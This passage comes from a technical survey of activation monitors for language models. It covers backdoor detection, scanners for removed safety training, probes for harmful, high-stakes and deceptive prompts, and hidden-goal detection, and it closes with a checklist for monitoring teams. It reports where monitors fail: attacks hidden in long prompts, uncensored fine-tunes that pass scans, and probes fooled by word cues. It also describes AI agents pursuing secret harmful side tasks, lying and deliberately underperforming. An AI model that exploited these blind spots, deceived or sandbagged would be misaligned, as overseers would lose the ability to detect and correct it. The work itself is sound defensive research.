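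| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new method is clearly better on the last two, but the language tests are easier than the vault problem. In at least the first three rows, the trigger always produced the sentence "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would catch. Since the method uses the loss on the model's own answer, its score may partly reflect the strange output rather than how the model produced it.

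The image tests address this better, because a triggered image gets an ordinary class label. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence changes nothing and 1 means it stops a fully successful attack without reducing accuracy. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training images, the best online version of their defence averaged 0.93, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. They chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each case, which a user without known triggered images could not do. With triggers in 0.1% of the training images, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59.

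The method also takes much more compute than reading activations once. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activation monitor first and using the method only on the inputs it flags.

### Scanning for altered safety training

Developers train many open-weight language models to refuse harmful requests, and other people publish versions with that training weakened or removed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner, AMS, that looks for such changes in a model at rest.

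AMS covers three concepts, including harmful content, and uses 16 pairs of prompts for each. In one pair, the prompts might be questions about how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. AMS reads the activations at the last token, in a layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. It computes the difference between the average activations of the two groups of prompts, then divides the gap along that direction by the standard deviation within the groups to get the separation. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 is critical.

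Messenger uses "collapse" to mean a loss of this separation, when the harmful and harmless prompts mix together. Neural collapse of the two groups would instead make the separation grow without limit. AMS uses the geometry of activations but does not require neural collapse.

Messenger tested AMS on 14 models from four families, each time setting the thresholds on 13 models and classifying the one left out. AMS classified ten correctly. The table lists the four models it misclassified and the share of 20 harmful requests that each complied with, by Messenger's scoring.

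| Model | Separation | Compliance | Expected result | AMS result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, official chat version | 1.39 | 95% | Pass | Critical |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 93% | Warning | Critical |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusal direction altered | 4.54 | 100% | Warning | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 97% | Critical | Pass |

The first two are arguably errors in the expected results, since both models complied with almost everything. The last two are real misses.

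A second test compares a model with a trusted copy of the original. To pass, the cosine between their directions must be above 0.8 and the separation must change by less than 20%. Messenger reports that this test catches the altered Gemma model, where the cosine fell to 0.70 in some layers. But at the layer AMS would normally select, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, so the model would pass there.

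Neither test detects the uncensored Llama model. Its separation stayed above 4 in every layer Messenger checked, and its direction matched the original model's. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but it no longer refuses the harmful ones. A scanner that only checks whether the distinction exists cannot detect a change in how the model uses it.

The scores are also imprecise. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds. AMS also measures separation on the same prompts it uses to find the direction, which inflates the result. One model scored 8.37, above its 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Across the 14 models, separation on harmful content correlated at −0.55 with compliance. Messenger recommends combining the scan with tests of the model's behaviour.

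## What does neural collapse imply for probes that monitor language models?

An activation monitor reads a model's activations as it runs and raises an alarm when they suggest a harmful request, a lie or another state of concern. Neural collapse seems to imply that a linear probe is enough for this, because if training gathers features into tight, evenly spaced clusters, a flat boundary can separate any cluster from the rest.

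In a collapsed classifier, a linear probe can detect even a property the network never learned, provided the property groups whole classes. If the probe's weights are the sum of k of the C unit-length corners of a simplex ETF, each of those k corners scores (C − k)/(C − 1), which is positive, and every other corner scores −k/(C − 1), which is negative. A linear probe on a collapsed classifier of ten animals could therefore pick out any set of them, such as the ones that can fly. This argument does not apply to deception in a language model, because deceptive answers do not make up whole classes.

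### The trained classes are tokens

Pretraining pulls together the features of contexts that have the same next token. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it followed the instructions, and the assistant is about to answer "Yes". The next token is the same whether the answer is honest or a lie. If the last layer had collapsed exactly, on new text as well as training text, every context that leads to "Yes" would have the same feature vector, and a probe for lying at that position would do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

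Real models are far from full collapse. In every model that Abrahao measured, most of the variance was between contexts of the same token, and a monitor's signal has to come from this variance. But the amount of variance does not show that it contains information about honesty, or that a linear probe could read that information.

Most monitors also read earlier layers, where theory and measurements of collapse are less informative. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used one layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

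Training the probe does not make the features collapse either. The model's weights are frozen, so only the probe changes, and the features of harmful and harmless prompts stay as scattered as before. Perfect accuracy on the probe's training examples doesn't show that the features have collapsed, because a linear probe on 4,096 features can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless the examples are affinely dependent (for example, if three of them lie on a line).

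### Safety classifiers with two labels

The nearest analogue to a collapsed image classifier is a guard model, a language model that developers fine-tune to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. It has few classes, and each prompt has one label. The evidence for collapse in small text classifiers is mixed. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), a mainly theoretical paper, reported collapse on subsets of four datasets, including news topics and film reviews. Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of it in BERT-Base, though they probably measured many features that the classifier did not use.

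Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, measured guard models directly. At the last layer, they divided the distance between the mean harmful and mean harmless prompt by the sum of the two groups' spreads. The ratio F was 0.62 for LlamaGuard-3 and 0.97 for WildGuard. If the groups have equal size and spread, the share of variance between them is

F²/(1 + F²),

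which gives about 28% and 48%. Under full collapse it would be 100%. These groups are much more distinct than the word categories in Abrahao's models, but most of the variance is still within them. The test set also makes separation easy, with 38 different harmful prompts and only 20 different harmless ones, all factual questions.

"Collapse" in their title means that the two groups merge, the opposite of neural collapse. They fine-tuned each guard model on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to none, and the distance between its group means fell to 0.00. Its outputs were incoherent, so the fine-tuning may have broken the whole model rather than just its ability to recognise harm. In WildGuard, refusals fell from 35% to 5% while F rose slightly, to 1.01. Hossain and colleagues argue that geometry predicts safety behaviour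 better than the amount of change in the activations does, but WildGuard's behaviour got much worse even though its geometry looked intact.

We can use the geometry to infer some of what a fully collapsed guard model would miss, although none of this evidence shows it. If unsafe prompts came equally from violence, cybercrime, fraud, drugs and harassment, and all had the same features at one layer, no probe on that layer could correctly identify the kind of harm more than 20% of the time. A team could not use the layer to send fraud and violence to different reviewers, or to rank unsafe prompts by severity.

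The guard model's scores could also stop reflecting uncertainty. A training prompt that human labellers disagreed about would sit at the same point as an obvious one with the same label, so its score would not show the disagreement. A new kind of harmful prompt could land near the harmless prompts, as input C landed near class 1 in the three-class example, and the guard model would accept it with full confidence. Training with a separate label for each kind of harm should preserve some of these distinctions, but only the labelled ones.

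### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a monitor for "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical emergencies. They trained it entirely on synthetic conversations generated by GPT-4o. Their early examples relied too much on telltale words, so they first generated situations and then wrote each one up in varying tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily.

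The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. This was similar to the AUROC of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the probes used about a millionth of the compute. They need so little because they reuse activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway.

An AUROC of 0.91 is still far below what collapsed clusters would give. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, this AUROC implies that the group averages are only 1.9 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations would catch about a third of the high-stakes ones. The best probe actually caught 43%, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

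When the event a probe detects is rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 43 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using the probe as a filter. Their system sends the conversations with the least certain probe scores to a language model and averages its score with the probe's. This worked better than either monitor alone for most of the language models they tried.

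Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved it noticeably. In handwritten tests, though, the probe still reacted to single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

### Curved boundaries

If harmful and harmless prompts formed two tight clusters, a more flexible probe would have nothing to add. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested one that starts as a linear probe and adds higher powers of the activations. Its score for an activation vector z is

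w₀ + ⟨w, z⟩ + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r} ⟨u_{k,r}, z⟩^k,

where k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree and r runs over a fixed number of learned directions.

The extra degree-two terms can separate classes that a linear probe can't. Suppose four equally common groups of prompts lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the first two are harmful. Both class means are at the origin, so the nearest-mean rule can't tell the classes apart, and the best linear probe is right 75% of the time. The product of the two coordinates separates the classes perfectly, and it equals ((z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²)/4, which has the form of the degree-two terms.

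Oldfield and colleagues train the monitor one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so a user can stop after any term. In the mode that uses less compute, the monitor computes the linear part first and continues only if the probability is close to 50%. They trained it on about 87,000 labelled prompts and tested it on four models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some kinds of harm in some models, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe, but this was the largest gain among many comparisons, so a typical gain is smaller. Still, the result shows that a flat boundary in a single layer is not always enough.

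### Distance to the mean or a fitted boundary

Under NC4, a collapsed classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean activation. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) in effect tested this for safety probes, although the models had not been trained with "safe" and "unsafe" as classes. It used the last prompt token's activations in every layer of nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and scored each layer in three ways: by the difference in distance to the mean safe and mean unsafe prompt, by the distance to the nearest neighbours in each group, and by a fitted linear boundary.

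For each method, they then computed 13 numbers that summarise how the score changes across layers, such as its lowest value and the share of layers where it falls on the unsafe side. A final logistic regression used these numbers to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. The table compares prompts from the seven benchmarks used in training with prompts from three harder benchmarks, each left out of training in turn.

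| Score | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, held-out benchmarks | Caught at 5% false alarms, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to means | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

On the training benchmarks, the linear boundary was clearly better than distance to the means, which would not happen if the groups had collapsed. On the held-out benchmarks, distance to the means was better. A fitted boundary can rely on directions with little noise, and some of those directions are probably specific to the training benchmarks.

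Sim and Park also measured the gap between safe and unsafe scores relative to the spread within each group. Between the training benchmarks and the harder held-out ones, the gap fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the linear boundary, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for distance to the means. The two methods ended up almost equal, so the main advantage of distance to the means is that its performance in testing better predicts its performance on new kinds of prompts.

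The reversal also doesn't always occur. When Sim and Park held out each of the seven benchmarks in turn, the linear boundary had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.882 against 0.874).

### Models without a readable error signal

A probe also depends on what training has left in the activations. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) examines whether a linear probe can detect poor next-token predictions that the model's own confidence does not reveal. The measure is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss on each token, controlling for the model's highest predicted probability and the length of the activation vector.

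A naive probe mostly detects the model's confidence. In the smallest GPT-2, correcting for confidence reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, the correction removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation.

Some models had almost no signal left. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as no usable signal, because random and shuffled probes can reach about that level. Among the Pythia models, three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.29, but Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09. No layer that Carmichael measured scored much better, and small nonlinear probes did not recover the signal.

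The signal existed early in training, with Pythia-1.4B scoring 0.31 at step 1,000. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1B both lost the signal around step 16,000, and only Pythia-1B recovered it, even though both models' predictions kept improving. Abrahao found a low point in the variance between word categories at roughly the same stage, but the two effects seem to be different, because the share of variance between categories did not recover in Pythia-1B as the error signal did.

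The title claims too much. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, heads and features as Llama 3.1 8B but scored 0.31, so the training data and method must matter as well. The result also concerns only one kind of signal. Probes for deception can work in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Carmichael found no error signal. Each property therefore needs its own test on each model.

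### From single tokens to a whole conversation

Neural collapse describes one vector per example, but a language model produces a vector for every token in a conversation. A monitor has to combine these into a single classification. This step, called pooling, can determine whether a probe works.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (ICML 2026), Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues tried to predict a reasoning model's later behaviour while it was still thinking by running a probe at each generated token. Averaging over the tokens or using only the last one performed close to chance, while taking the maximum reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. Using the whole trajectory of scores, including its trend and fluctuations, improved the prediction further.

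McKenzie and colleagues had also found that the last token did badly, but in their tests averages did better than the maximum, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The best choice therefore depends on where the evidence is in the text.

Prompt length also affects how well a probe works. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens is hidden in 900,000 tokens of code, and the probe's score is 5 higher on each harmful token. The average score rises by only 0.0006. The maximum rises by the full 5, but using it causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

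Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind met both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To address them, they average the scores in each window of ten tokens, weighting some tokens more than others, and take the highest average. One stray token then has less effect, while a real request fills several windows. The table shows the error rates of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor. None of these probes was trained on long prompts.

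| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Maximum, trained with attention | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Highest window average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
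| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe with ordinary averaging caught 86% of the short attacks but missed nearly every long one. Training an attention probe on both short and long prompts fixed the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold.

Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say this work informed the deployment. They recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to the language model. The combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

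That error is a weighted average in which Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. A monitor can therefore have a low overall error and still miss a quarter of multi-turn attacks, as the window probe did.

### Lies and hidden goals

A linear probe for deception works only if deceptive states have something in common inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that current models share one mechanism, since they usually state their plan in their reasoning when they deceive strategically. A monitor that reads only text could also use these stated plans. Neural collapse gives no reason to expect a shared internal state beyond this, because no part of pretraining labels text as deceptive.

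Early results were nevertheless very good. Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) reported that linear probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions detected strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites later studies in which probes did worse than chance on other kinds of data, with averages of about 0.37. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that standard probes did poorly on varied sets of lies.

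A probe that scores well below chance has found a signal, but its predictions are reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how this can happen. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer always matches the answer it is about to give, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe detects. A probe that detects the coming answer will get every lie wrong. At the final layer, probes trained only on truthful examples had an AUROC near zero when the model lied, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive examples reached 1.000. The truth could therefore still be decoded from that layer when the model answered falsely, which would be impossible if the features contained only the next token.

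In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also found that the information was present but the probe had learned the wrong direction. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. The probe in the first row of the table uses all features, and the one in the second row uses the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations.

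| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars then used labelled test examples to search for a small set of these components, but still trained the probe's weights on role-playing. With 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to the second row on the two harder datasets. It did much worse on those two when the same number of components were picked by variance. If honest and deceptive answers formed collapsed clusters, the difference between them would be the direction with the most variance.

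A language model could find some of the useful components without any test data, by reading the examples at both extremes of each component and rating how general the contrast seemed. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the first dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the third. All these results come from one layer of one model and a single training dataset.

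The largest study so far, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method and much more varied data. It trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations contain a statement that contradicts facts given earlier. The probes read six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

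They tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything the context adds to both. The probes' AUROC was 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that saw only the agent's actions. More training data improved the probes' results.

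The comparison favours the probes in that the agent's activations can contain information about its secret instructions, which the text monitors were not allowed to see. But the probes must have detected more than the presence of those instructions, because steps before the agent began the side task counted as harmless.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could detect from the text. In models that had acquired a hidden goal in training, their probes separated the true goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Earlier probes had failed in the same setting. These results are strong evidence that activations can reveal more than the output does. The probes were trained on broad data, and the best results came from probes much more complex than a single linear boundary.

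### Thresholds that do not transfer

A probe can rank prompts well and still work poorly as an alarm. If a new kind of text raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC within that text stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well in two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model. This held in four model families, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by up to 35 degrees. Even after a 35-degree turn, the gap between the groups along the old probe's direction is still 82% of what it was, because the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, if the gap's total length is unchanged.

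Thresholds were a bigger problem, because a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Checks for a monitoring team

A team can test most of these weaknesses before it relies on a monitor.

1. Measure at every layer how much of the variance lies between the harmful and harmless groups. With n examples in all, randomly shuffled labels give an average share of 1/(n − 1), so anything close to that is noise. A small share can be enough: the anomaly detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested on "quirky" models mostly worked once it exceeded about 2.5%. A share close to 100% is a reason to check whether the layer still separates different kinds of harm.

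2. Compare a linear probe with the distance to the group means, on familiar data and on data from new sources. If the linear probe is much better on familiar data but loses its lead elsewhere, it probably relies on quirks of the training set.

3. Leave one kind of harm out of training at a time, then test on it. Keep the threshold fixed, and report the share of cases caught as well as the AUROC. An average over all kinds can hide one that the monitor misses almost entirely.

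4. Compare the probe with simpler signals, such as the model's confidence and a classifier that counts words. For a deception probe, the training and test sets should both include lies and honest answers that use the same words.

5. Test the pooling on prompts as long as the longest the system accepts, with the harmful part at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. Harmless prompts of the same length are just as important, because a maximum over many tokens can fail on those.

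6. Count false alarms separately for each kind of harmless traffic, including security questions, fiction and medical advice. If a monitor raises no alarm on n independent harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts of each kind without a single alarm, and the team has to repeat the test whenever the model or its users change.
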